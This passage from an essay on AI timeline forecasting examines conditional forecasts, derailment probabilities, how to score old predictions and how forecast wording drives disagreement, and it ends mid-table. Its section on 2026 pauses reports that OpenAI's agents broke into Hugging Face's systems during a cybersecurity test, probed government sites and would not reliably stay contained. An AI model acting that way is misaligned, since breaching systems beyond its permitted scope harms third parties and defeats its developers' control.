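Sanders and Allyn-Feuer (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, gave each kind of interruption its own probability. Their target is AI that can do nearly any human task for $25 an hour or less. They deliberately set this target above "cheap but uneven AGI", so it is much harder to reach than loosely human-level AI.

Their estimate is the product of ten probabilities. Five describe what developers have to achieve by 2043:

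- find the algorithms (60%),
- train the AI fast enough (40%),
- get the running cost down to $25 an hour (16%),
- build cheap and capable robots (60%),
- massively expand the production of chips and electric power (46%).

These multiply to about 1.06%. The other five are the chances of avoiding each interruption, given that the world is otherwise on track. The last column shows them as constant yearly rates over the twenty years to 2043.

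| Interruption | Chance of avoiding it | Chance that it derails AI | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 70% | 30% | 1.8% |
| War | 70% | 30% | 1.8% |
| Delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Pandemic | 90% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Severe depression | 95% | 5% | 0.3% |
| Any of the five | 38% | 62% | 4.9% |

Multiplying 1.06% by 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 gives the final figure of 0.4%.

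The interruptions divide the estimate by about 2.7, while the technical requirements divide it by about 94. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, the interruptions account for about 18% of the total reduction. The running-cost requirement alone reduces the estimate more than the interruptions do, dividing it by more than six.

By the same numbers, Sanders and Allyn-Feuer's estimate would rise from 0.40% to 0.63% if they assumed away war and pandemics. Also assuming away depressions would bring it to 0.67%, and adding regulation would bring it to 0.95%. It would reach 1.06%, just enough to make their title false, only if they also assumed away delays caused by AI. Regulation makes a bigger difference than pandemics and depressions combined, and it is the item that the older conditions are least clear about.

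The overall rate of 4.9% a year includes temporary interruptions, because an interruption counts as a derailment here if it delays transformative AGI past 2043. If AI was on course for 2042, a two-year recession would be enough. If each interruption ended AI research for good, a rate this high would leave a forecaster whose catastrophe-free median is 25 years away with no median date.

### Objections to multiplying

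In a long debate about the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that its estimate required too many separate things to go right. Algorithms that turned out much better than expected, for example, could make up for expensive chips. He compared the method to estimating the chance that a sum of five random quantities is above its average by requiring each quantity to be above its own average, which gives one in thirty-two instead of the correct answer of one half.

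The reply from the paper's side was that the ten numbers are conditional probabilities, so they can be multiplied as long as each one assumes the earlier steps succeeded. Another commenter objected that falling running costs and growing chip production go together. Sanders and Allyn-Feuer agreed that they were "massively correlated", and added that without the earlier successes their figure for chip production would have been far lower than 46%.

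That answers the mathematical complaint but not the practical one, which is that people find it hard to imagine a world where several unlikely things have already happened and judge the next step from inside it. They tend to give the probability they would give today. The paper's 30% chance of derailment by war looks like an example. Most of the case for it concerns Taiwan, but a critic in the same discussion argued that a world that has massively expanded chip production will probably have done so in many countries, so a war over Taiwan would matter much less. A co-author called this a great criticism and accepted that the figure may be too high because they had been thinking of today's factories.

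The critic also argued that if the five technical steps have only about a 1% chance of happening by 2043, then in futures where they do happen, they probably happen just before the deadline. That would leave hardly any time for a war or a pandemic to derail progress. The reply was that the derailments come earlier. The first five factors give the probability of transformative AGI assuming no derailment, and the last five give the probability of no derailment in worlds that would otherwise have reached it. The product of all ten is therefore an all-things-considered forecast. The critic thought the paper was inconsistent with this reading, because its case for some derailments, such as engineered pandemics, assumed that AGI already existed. According to the reply, AGI was expected to come well before the cheaper and more capable version that the paper forecasts.

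Christiano had a related complaint about the 70% figure for war. He didn't understand what it was the probability of, or why it belonged in the multiplication. The paper had already cited the many ways complicated projects go wrong in setting its 60% for algorithms. If ordinary setbacks had lowered that number, multiplying by the 70% might count some of them twice.

In my view the most damaging criticism was that the paper allowed for bad surprises and not for good ones.

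An arms race, an investment boom or help from an expensive early AGI could make the 2043 deadline achievable again, just as a war could put it out of reach. Giving each of these three a 5% chance raises the estimate from 0.4% to about 14%. The critic admitted that 5% might be too high, since most worlds that miss the deadline would miss it by decades, but even 1% each gives about 3%. The authors replied that they hadn't explicitly allowed for such scenarios and that it was "very reasonable" to do so.

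The no-catastrophe condition removes bad surprises but keeps good ones, so a respondent who follows it should give a somewhat earlier date than one who imagines an ordinary, uneventful future. The same imbalance affects any forecast that rules out a list of interruptions.

### How likely a catastrophe is

A second set of numbers comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), about 170 people took part, half of them superforecasters and half subject experts. They made their own forecasts, then debated in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament's 59 questions. The paper treats the results as the gold standard for estimating future biological catastrophes, but warns that they aren't necessarily right, because the superforecasters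 and experts disagreed substantially.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If the yearly rate of catastrophes is constant, a probability *p* of at least one by 2100, 78 years after the tournament, corresponds to a rate of −ln(1 − *p*)/78.

| Event by 2100 | Median expert | Yearly rate | Median superforecaster | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
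| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 0.29% | 9% | 0.12% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 0.16% | 2.1% | 0.03% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 8% | 0.11% | 4% | 0.05% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 0.08% | 1% | 0.01% |

The expert figures for AI and nuclear weapons come from specialists in those subjects, so they don't add up to the total in any meaningful way.

Sanders and Allyn-Feuer's figures for war and pandemics together imply a derailment rate of about 2.3% a year. That is eight times the experts' rate for catastrophes of every kind, and nineteen times the superforecasters'. Most of the gap probably comes from the difference in thresholds. A war that ruined Taiwan's chip factories would count as a derailment even if it killed far fewer than 800 million people, the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe.

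The scope of the condition matters more than the exact odds of disaster. Accounting for the experts' 0.29% chance of disaster would move a 25-year median by only about a year, but dropping a condition that also excludes regional wars, recessions and regulation could move it much more.

### When progress causes the interruption

Interruptions may depend on how AI is progressing, though all of these conversions treat them as independent of it. A government that expects a rival to build powerful AI first may be more willing to attack its chip supply. AI that is good at biology could help someone make a pathogen. A failure that frightens people without doing lasting harm could bring regulation, and such failures become more likely as AI becomes more capable. The correlation can also be negative. As the critic of Sanders and Allyn-Feuer noted, strict regulation slows research, so a world where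 research has gone quickly probably doesn't have strict regulation.

Suppose 25% of possible futures are on track to reach the target by some year, and interruptions happen in 30% of all futures. If the two are independent, the all-things-considered probability of reaching the target is 25% × 0.7, or 17.5%. If fast progress makes interruptions more likely, so that they happen in 60% of the on-track futures and 20% of the rest, the overall interruption rate is still 30%, but the probability of reaching the target falls to 10%. If fast progress instead tends to coincide with peace, and only 10% of the on-track futures are interrupted, the probability is 22.5%.

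The two ways of following the condition agree when AI and catastrophe are independent, but can give different answers when they are not. A respondent who imagines the same world without the interruptions should answer 25% in each case. If AI progress makes interruptions more likely, a respondent who discards the interrupted futures, as Kruel's formula suggests, should answer 10/70, or about 14%, because AI research was slow in most of the remaining futures.

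A respondent who thinks AI is likely to provoke a war has to decide whether "no catastrophe" means a world where AI advanced and, by luck, no war followed, or a world where AI never got far enough to start one. None of the wordings specifies which. Most people who ask for a catastrophe-free date presumably want the first.

### Korb's objection

Kevin Korb, a specialist in Bayesian reasoning at Monash University, gave Kruel the years 2050, 2200 and 2500. He added, "The assumptions, by the way, are unrealistic. There will be disruptions."

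Korb was answering the version of the condition that also required beneficial political and economic development. He is almost certainly right about that version, because two centuries are very unlikely to pass without a bad government or a depression. The requirement that no catastrophe halts progress is easier to meet, since many disruptions don't halt it. But even the tournament's rates, if they stayed constant over the roughly 190 years to his median date, imply a 42% chance of a catastrophe on the experts' figures and about 20% on the superforecasters'. Over the two-year timelines that some forecasters gave in 2026, the same rates imply a chance well under 1%, so his objection to those forecasts is much weaker.

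The usual reply is that an unrealistic condition can still be useful. A date that assumes no catastrophe isolates the technical question of how hard the AI is to build, and the risk of catastrophe can be factored in later. AI researchers know something about the technical question but have no special knowledge of wars or depressions.

A second reason for the condition applies especially to deliberate slowdowns. The critic of Sanders and Allyn-Feuer wanted to leave regulation out of the forecast because he usually wanted to say "here's what happens if we don't do something about it". The AI Futures Project is in the same position, since it published proposals in the summer of 2026 for pacing AI development in the United States. A forecast that already assumed their success would be of little use in arguing for them.

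Both replies depend on someone adding the interruptions back in before planning around the date. They are also weaker when progress itself causes the interruption, because the technical question then can't be fully separated from the political one. Korb's complaint is fair against anyone who drops the condition from a conditional date and presents the result as a prediction.

### The pauses of 2026

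Two leading AI companies deliberately slowed parts of their training in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI afterwards paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, the company held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until 28 August. Anthropic stopped using some higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it described in August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

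In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress. Later that month, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*.

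Kruel's original wording doesn't rule out any of this, because there was no global catastrophe and progress didn't halt. A forecast made on those terms therefore has to include any delay the pauses cause. The same is true of Legg's condition and probably of the surveys', since a few weeks at two companies is hardly a major disruption to science. Kruel's later versions are unclear on this, because stopping to fix a dangerous system might be a good example of beneficial development. Lifland and Jurkovic's condition plainly excludes "self-imposed" slowdowns, and so does the AI Futures Project's. The group published its new condition on 16 August, two days before OpenAI announced its two-week pause, so the world it describes already differed slightly from the real one.

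So far, the wording of the condition makes little difference to the forecast dates. A two-week pause at one company can delay that company by about two weeks, and its competitors may not pause. An industry-wide agreement of the kind Amodei wants could last for years, and forecasts that excluded it would then give very different dates from forecasts that included it.

The pauses also make it hard to separate what developers can't do from what they choose not to do. OpenAI stopped because its agents wouldn't reliably stay where it had put them, which could count as either a voluntary slowdown or an unsolved technical problem. Halstead thinks it plausible that alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what its developers intend, will hold back the automated coder. No company would lay off its engineers and rely on agents that attack other companies during a test. If a pause lasts only until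 the agents are reliable enough to use, a forecast of progress "as fast as is technically feasible" should arguably include it.

The events of 2026 are also evidence of dependence, since more capable agents caused the incidents that led to the pauses. The incidents haven't yet led to a ban. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary and doesn't require anyone to slow down.

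## Judging such a forecast after the fact

To score a conditional forecast, someone has to decide whether AI met the target and whether the condition held. If the condition failed, the forecast is void and counts as neither right nor wrong.

A bet can work the same way. Suppose a ticket costs 40p and pays £1 if AI meets the loose target by 2035. If a global catastrophe halts progress first, the buyer gets the 40p back. The price is fair if AI has a 40% chance of meeting the target by 2035, given no such catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe doesn't affect the fair price, because the buyer neither gains nor loses money on the bet if one happens.

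The timing of the verdict matters a little. Suppose judges mark a forecast correct as soon as AI arrives, and void it only if a catastrophe comes first. In the earlier example, with a catastrophe-free median of 25 years and a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, about 54% of the 25-year forecasts they score will come true, instead of 50%. The error is tiny over short periods.

### Rules that Kruel didn't write

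Kruel named no judge and set no test for his target. A forecast that Legg added to his blog post of December 2011 shows what can go wrong. He expected to see "an impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years". It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, essentially all learned, and would solve a range of simple problems. By the end of 2019, rudimentary learned versions of each ability existed, but apparently nobody had combined them. In 2022, DeepMind released Gato, a single network that could play video games, caption images, chat and control a robot arm. It couldn't hear, which a strict judge would count against it. One LessWrong commenter thought that a serious effort could have produced something similar in 2019. But Legg had forecast that he would see such a system, so as worded the forecast missed by two or three years, even if the system was feasible in time.

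Even narrow milestones can be hard to judge. In a table of forecasts and outcomes, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* dates the ability to sort previously unknown objects into classes to 2021. Yet the researchers surveyed in 2022 gave it an even chance of arriving by 2025. Either they didn't know what AI could already do, or they had a harder test in mind.

Nilsson's substitute target is AI that performs around 80% of human jobs. Readers who discussed it under *QA with experts on risks from AI 2* couldn't agree on how to count jobs, though the target sounds easier to check. If every kind of job counts equally, an occupation with one worker matters as much as truck driving. If jobs count by the number of people who do them, the list changes as machines take over the work. Nilsson gave a 10% chance of reaching the target by 2030, so someone will soon have to choose how to count.

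Judging a forecast also requires knowing when its period ends. In the comments on *2025 in AI predictions*, a LessWrong post that collects forecasts, one forecaster had to point out that the period for his prediction hadn't ended. People can also easily give a conditional forecast a deadline its author never set. Another reader asked how the year 2035 had become attached to a prediction by Forethought, a research group. Forethought had predicted a century of progress in a decade once transformative AI arrived, so that decade hadn't begun.

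### Whether COVID-19 voided the forecasts of 2011

The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. That is roughly 0.2% of humanity, far below the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's 10% threshold for a catastrophe, but most people would still call the pandemic a global catastrophe. Under Kruel's original wording, judging the forecast therefore depends on whether the pandemic halted progress.

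The pandemic did not halt AI progress. Besides GPT-3, 2020 produced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which easily won that year's main contest in the field. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that AI completes half the time. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says this length doubled every seven months up to the middle of 2024, a period that includes the pandemic. METR has few models from 2020 and 2021, so its trend could hide a delay of some months caused by closed laboratories or the shortage of chips, but such a delay would not count as a halt.

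Even if "halts" was loose phrasing for "badly disrupts" and the pandemic delayed AI research by a whole year, that would do little to excuse a missed forecast. The delay can't have affected any date before 2020, and a forecaster who gave 2025 would have to show that AI met the target in 2026.

The other versions of the condition work less well. Kruel's formula required no wars and no disasters anywhere. Read literally, it voids every forecast made under it, because there was a war in Syria when he sent it out. "Beneficial political and economic development" is harder to judge. World output fell by about 3% in 2020, but a respondent in 2011 presumably had the whole period in mind, and the world economy grew a good deal between 2011 and 2026. AI Impacts summarises the condition on Kruel's medians as "business as usual", a phrase few people would apply to 2020. A reader who knew only that summary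 could void forecasts that Kruel's wording would not.

A better rule would have defined a halt. For example, it could have voided the forecast if a disaster kept every laboratory from improving on the best existing system in any of the four fields for two years. COVID-19 would have fallen well short of that threshold, and so would the pauses of 2026.

### Mathematics and programming in late 2026

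The loose target sets a separate minimum in each field, and AI most clearly reaches it in mathematics. In July 2025, Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with answers a computer can check. The best system at the time solved about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's leading model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6%. It then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the set in June 2026 and cut it from 50 problems to 43, but the corrections can't account for a rise that large.

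In 2023, AI researchers thought it would take 22 years for AI to have an even chance of routinely proving theorems fit for top journals. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it hasn't released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim and judge whether the result is interesting. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Outside mathematicians will need much longer than a few days to check them. If even a tenth of the manuscripts are sound and new, the model has produced more mathematics than most professionals do in a career.

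METR can no longer reliably measure the best programming systems. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) gives Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, a time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning it succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks.

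Wiblin thinks the figure is less impressive than it sounds because the tasks are cleanly specified and come from the kind of work AI does best. METR also times people who have never seen the code before. He thinks someone who knew it well might in some cases need as little as a tenth of the time, or 1.6 hours for a 16-hour task.

According to the rule of thumb that Wiblin takes from METR, when AI has a 50% success rate at tasks of a given length, it always succeeds at a third of them, sometimes succeeds at another third, and never succeeds at the rest. If "sometimes" means half the time, the overall rate is 1/3 + 1/6, or 50%. A second attempt at each task raises the rate to 58%. Unlimited attempts can't raise it above 67%, so a company that relied on AI alone would never finish a third of this work. A human programmer would fail at some of these tasks too, though probably not the same ones.

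People still supervise AI's work. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May, but somebody had to accept that code. At OpenAI, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). Kruel didn't say how much help was allowed. Professional programmers also need advice from colleagues during a day's work, so an AI that needs it isn't obviously worse than they are.

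### Science and engineering

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues directly tested research ability. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both results. Repeating one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same outcome.

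Two cases are a very small sample, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. The judges had answered the same questions themselves, so they knew the subject unusually well but had a stake in their own approach. NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of submissions, so rejection alone doesn't put an AI below human level. Still, the agents succeeded only at the part of the work that resembles programming.

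The evidence that AI can make discoveries is less clear. On 23 September, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to find a new enzyme system (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). A group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). If the group is right, Claude may have contributed usefully, as a good colleague would, but the case doesn't show that it would have found the enzymes alone.

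Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its own research Claude does. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it rated Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and even at face value, they mean that people still led about three-quarters of the work.

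Engineering is the hardest field to judge. The only engineering Kirgis and colleagues' agents did was building software for experiments, which Kruel's list already covers under programming. Other engineers design bridges, engines and chemical plants. Part of their work is calculation, which an AI that does research mathematics should handle well, but they also have to find out why a pump keeps failing or what a supplier can really deliver.

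According to Wiblin, METR and others have found that AI improves fastest where feedback is plentiful, because developers can train it on problems with answers that a computer can check. By that logic, AI should be much better at designs that engineers can test in simulation than at designs that take months to build and try out. The closest his survey comes to field evidence is a real café and a real shop where AI managers had to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He concludes that AI still struggles to run a business. Running a café involves some of the same messy work as an engineering project.

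The loose target probably doesn't require a robot with physical skills, since engineers mostly direct construction rather than do it. If it does, AI has probably not met it. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters still expected to wait until 2032 for a system that could both assemble a model car and pass the question's other tests.

### Whether AI has met the target

The best case for "yes" depends on the words "roughly as good as humans". Kruel didn't require AI to work unsupervised, choose its own problems or match the leaders of a field, so the standard can be an ordinary professional with a well-specified problem. AI is far better than that person at mathematics, and at least as good at programming tasks that take a day or so. Most scientists and engineers spend much of their time on calculation, code, data and reading, which AI does well, and most don't make famous discoveries or get into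 NeurIPS at the first attempt. The final wording, preserved in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, also allows AI to be "better, perhaps unevenly", so it doesn't matter that AI is so much better at mathematics than at other skills.

The best case for "no" is that AI has to be good enough at all four of science, mathematics, engineering and programming, so 722 manuscripts don't make up for a weakness in science. In the one direct test of research, people who knew the questions rejected the results. Nobody has shown anything comparable to FrontierMath in engineering outside software. Well-specified problems also leave out much of what makes a scientist's job science, because a scientist has to decide what is worth asking and when an answer is good enough.

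The case for "no" is currently stronger. A fair judge would probably pass AI in mathematics and programming, fail it narrowly in science, and ask for more evidence on engineering. But the verdict in science rests on two case studies of models that have since been surpassed, and a few good papers from unsupervised agents could overturn it. A judge who takes "good at science" to mean "good at the tasks scientists give it" could already answer "yes" in good faith.

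### The forecasts of 2011 and 2012 so far

Hardly anyone would say that AI had met the loose target by the end of 2025, which makes that a better date for scoring than October 2026, when the answer is less clear. METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, the model that impressed programmers that winter, was only about five hours. Wiblin recalls that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer, was still calling AI agents "slop" in October 2025.

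A common way to score a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always gets 0.25. The table shows Brier scores for the forecasts of ten of Kruel's interviewees, using linear interpolation between the dates they gave.

| Interviewee | 10%, 50% and 90% dates | Implied chance by end of 2025 | Score if not met by then | Score if met by then |
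|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Loosemore | 2015, 2020, 2025 | 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Monica Anderson | 2020, 2026, 2034 | 43% | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Abram Demski | 2017, 2027, 2062 | 42% | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Shane Legg | 2018, 2028, 2050 | 38% | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Laurent Orseau | 2017, 2032, 2100 | 31% | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Eray Ozkural | 2025, 2030, 2045 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Nils Nilsson | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Under 10% | Under 0.01 | Over 0.81 |
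| Tim Finin | 2031, 2111, 2211 | Under 10% | Under 0.01 | Over 0.81 |
| Brandon Rohrer | 2032, 2052, 2072 | Under 10% | Under 0.01 | Over 0.81 |
| Kevin Korb | 2050, 2200, 2500 | Under 10% | Under 0.01 | Over 0.81 |

The respondents weren't all forecasting the same thing. Loosemore, Anderson, Orseau, Ozkural and Korb answered about the four named fields, before Kruel changed the question to allow for uneven ability. Legg, Demski, Finin and Rohrer answered about "human-level" intelligence, and Nilsson about jobs. Finin answered 20, 100 and 200 years, which the table counts from 2011.

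Loosemore, who works on general AI, is the only one of the ten whose 90% date has passed, and his forecast is the clearest failure. His 50% date was 2020, when no system came close in any of the four fields. A judge could find the target met in 2026, just a year after his 90% date, but he put only 10% on any date after 2025.

Anderson's 50% date is 2026, which ends in less than three months. She also gave a 90% chance that by 2022 a program would "truly" understand a human language as well as a 14-year-old does. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November of that year. Whether her forecast came true with a month to spare or has yet to come true depends on what she meant by "truly", and no benchmark can settle that.

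Six of the ten gave a 10% chance of reaching the target by a date in or before 2025, and all six dates passed without it. Each of the six had put the chance of that outcome at 90%. Even if the forecasts had been about unrelated events, six well-judged 10% chances would all fail to come true 53% of the time (0.9⁶). Because they were about nearly the same event, they provide even less evidence than six separate forecasts would.

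The next 50% dates are Demski's, 2027, and Legg's, 2028. Legg told TIME that he made his prediction more than two decades ago, long before the interview with Kruel. If human-level AI arrived in early 2028, a prediction that old would be impressively accurate. But Legg never said which test the AI had to pass, so his critics and admirers may well disagree about whether he was right.

The pooled 50% date from Kruel's interviews, 2035, has not arrived yet. The experts' pooled 10% date was 2025, so a straight line between the two points gives about a 14% chance, or one in seven, by 2026. If a judge decided that AI met the loose target in 2026, that would not by itself show that the experts were nine years too pessimistic.

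### How little one outcome shows

After Tromp told Kruel that computers would master only well-defined, specialised tasks in his lifetime, a LessWrong reader mentioned Tromp's record at Go. Late in 2010 he had won a long-standing $1,000 bet by beating a Go program, and in early 2012 he lost to a stronger one. The reader gave him some credit for predicting when computers would overtake him, but admitted that luck played a large part. That seems about right, because winning such a bet is evidence that someone understands computer Go but only weak evidence that their forty-year forecast is reliable.

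The arithmetic of the Brier score shows how much luck matters. If the true probability of an event is *q* and a forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first part is luck that no forecaster can avoid, and the second is the penalty for being wrong about the odds. Suppose the true chance of AI by some year is 10% and a forecaster says 30%. The error adds 0.04 to their score on average. But their actual score will be 0.09 if AI doesn't arrive and 0.49 if it does, so the outcome affects the score far more than the error does. It would take about 36 independent forecasts of this kind before the advantage of someone who correctly said 10% was twice as large as the typical effect of luck, but AI will reach the loose target at most once.

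A single outcome can still help us choose between forecasts that differ widely. Loosemore gave a 10% chance that AI would miss the target through the end of 2025, and Ozkural gave 90%. Someone who had trusted them equally should now think Ozkural's forecast is nine times as likely to be the better one. Legg gave the same outcome 62%, so it favours Ozkural over him by a factor of only about 1.5. That moves even odds to roughly 60:40, a shift that the difference between their questions could easily cancel out.

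The forecasts were also less precise than their dates suggest. Demski, then a doctoral student working on AI, told Kruel that he had doubled and halved his estimates within the past few minutes. His median was 15 years, which would fall in about 2019 if halved and 2042 if doubled.

Scoring the whole arrival distribution gets more information from a single event than checking one date. A judge can calculate the Brier score for each year and add up the results. A simple check of the pooled median counts the forecast as a success if AI meets the target in 2034 and as a failure if AI meets it in 2036, but the summed yearly scores for those two outcomes differ by only 0.08.

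## How much disagreement comes from the wording

Two forecasters who name different years may disagree about AI, or they may have answered different questions. A reader can find out which by converting both forecasts to the same target, condition and percentile, then checking how many years still separate them.

Changing the target is usually the hardest step, because forecasters seldom give a date for someone else's milestone. Changing the condition requires guessing how likely the forecasters thought the excluded events were. Matching percentiles is easy if both forecasters published a whole distribution.

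It also matters whether a date comes from a model or from the forecaster's own judgement. In January 2026, Eli Lifland's median for an automated coder was about 1.5 years later than his model's. His median for a more general AI was 1.5 years earlier than the model's because, as he explained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the model ignores the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. Anyone who compared his judgement with another person's model output could find a disagreement that didn't exist.

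### Kokotajlo and the expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave a median forecast of 2050 for AGI. On 2 April, Daniel Kokotajlo gave a median forecast of mid-2028 for an automated coder. The dates are about 22 years apart, and the questions differ in nearly every respect.

| | Expert panel | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Software engineering at an AI company |
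| Standard | The 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | The company would sooner lose all its engineers than its AI |
| Price and release | At most five times the cost of human labour, and on sale | No requirement |
| Who decides | A majority of the panel | No judge named |
| Condition | AGI arrives before 2100 | Unclear in April; since August, no slowdown |
| Whose median | The median of many experts' answers | One person's |

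"Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI) is closer to the panel's milestone. AI Futures Project defines it as AI that can match or beat the best human specialists at "virtually all cognitive tasks". This requires more skill than the panel's milestone, but the AI needn't be cheap, for sale or widely recognised.

In February, Kokotajlo's median time from full coding automation to superintelligence was about one year. TED-AI should arrive between the two, which suggests a date of mid-2029 at the latest. But medians don't add up exactly. Lifland's median for the same interval was two years, yet his medians for an automated coder (early 2032) and TED-AI (January 2035) were about three years apart. A modest chance of a very long wait can cause this discrepancy. Using two years instead of one for Kokotajlo's interval gives mid-2030 for TED-AI.

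The panel's system also has to be on sale at a reasonable price, and most panelists have to agree that it is AGI. Allowing three years to meet these requirements would be generous, since Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects companies to release very powerful systems, or ones close to them, soon after building them. Adding three years moves Kokotajlo's date to mid-2033.

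We must then adjust the panel's date to assume no slowdowns. If we count the futures in which AGI never arrives, the panel's figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Nobody knows how much of the delay panelists attributed to pauses, but we can take a high estimate from Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 40% chance that the United States and China agree to a well-designed pause before AI becomes impossible to stop. He thinks a good pause could gain 20 to 50 years.

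Suppose the panelists agreed, and also thought AGI would not arrive by 2050 in any future with a pause. Then every arrival by 2050 would come from the other 60% of futures, where the chance of AGI would be 33% by 2039 and 67% by 2050, and would pass 50% in about 2044.

| Step | Kokotajlo | Panel | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | mid-2028 | 2050 | about 22 years |
| Replace the automated coder with TED-AI | mid-2030 | 2050 | about 20 years |
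| Add three years for price, release and agreement | mid-2033 | 2050 | about 17 years |
| Remove pauses from the panel's forecast | mid-2033 | 2044 | about 11 years |

So the wording explains at most about half the gap, even with assumptions that each favour a large effect. If release and recognition take one year and the panelists had few pauses in mind, nearly 20 years of the gap would remain.

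Comparing forecasts under the same conditions can also widen the gap between them. Kokotajlo's April date may have allowed for slowdowns. If it did, it should be compared with the panel's all-things-considered median of about 2057, which makes the gap seven years wider than the one between the published dates.

The gap also depends on which percentile is compared. One commenter read the AI Futures Project's August charts as showing a 23% chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027. The panel reaches a similar probability in about 2039, eleven years later. Comparing only the medians would exaggerate the two sides' disagreement about the near future.

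### Why the share depends on the target

Comparing the forecasts on the panel's target gave one estimate of how much disagreement comes from the wording, but comparing them on Kokotajlo's target might have given a very different one. Suppose one forecaster, Ana, thinks that once AI is good at research, every other cognitive skill will follow within a year, while another, Ben, expects the remaining skills to take much longer.

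| | Loose target | Full AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2030 | 2031 |
| Ben | 2032 | 2050 |

If Ana publishes her date for the loose target and Ben publishes his for full AGI, they appear to disagree by 20 years. If both are asked about full AGI, their dates are 19 years apart, so the wording accounts for only one year of the gap. If both are asked about the loose target, their dates are two years apart, so the wording accounts for 18. Both calculations are correct. They give different results because Ana and Ben mostly disagree about how long AI can be good at research and still bad at other things, which doesn't affect their dates when the question is only about research.

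Kokotajlo resembles Ana. If the panelists resemble Ben, they might expect an automated coder fairly soon, and most of the 22-year gap would then come from their views on what happens after that. The bound of one half applies only when comparing forecasts of the panel's target.

When Sandberg and Bostrom asked the Oxford audience in 2011 for a milestone that would put human-level machine intelligence within five years, one person named rat-level intelligence, another a toddler-level AI, and another an AI that was itself a human-level AI researcher. The audience also disagreed about what the machine would be like. Of 32 people, eight thought the most likely route was a close copy of a human brain, twelve something inspired by the brain, and twelve something completely artificial. A working copy of a brain would presumably have all of a person's skills at once, so people who expected one had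 little reason to separate the loose target from full AGI, while those who expected an artificial design had much more.

Alexander estimates the size of several such gaps. He defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He assumes no nuclear war or similar catastrophe and no international pause. He then estimates how much longer it will take to get AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, and AI that could produce a century's worth of technology in a year if it controlled labs and factories.

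His uncertainty about those waits can stand in for three people who all expect AGI in 2034:

| | Short gaps (his 25% figures) | Middling gaps (50%) | Long gaps (75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
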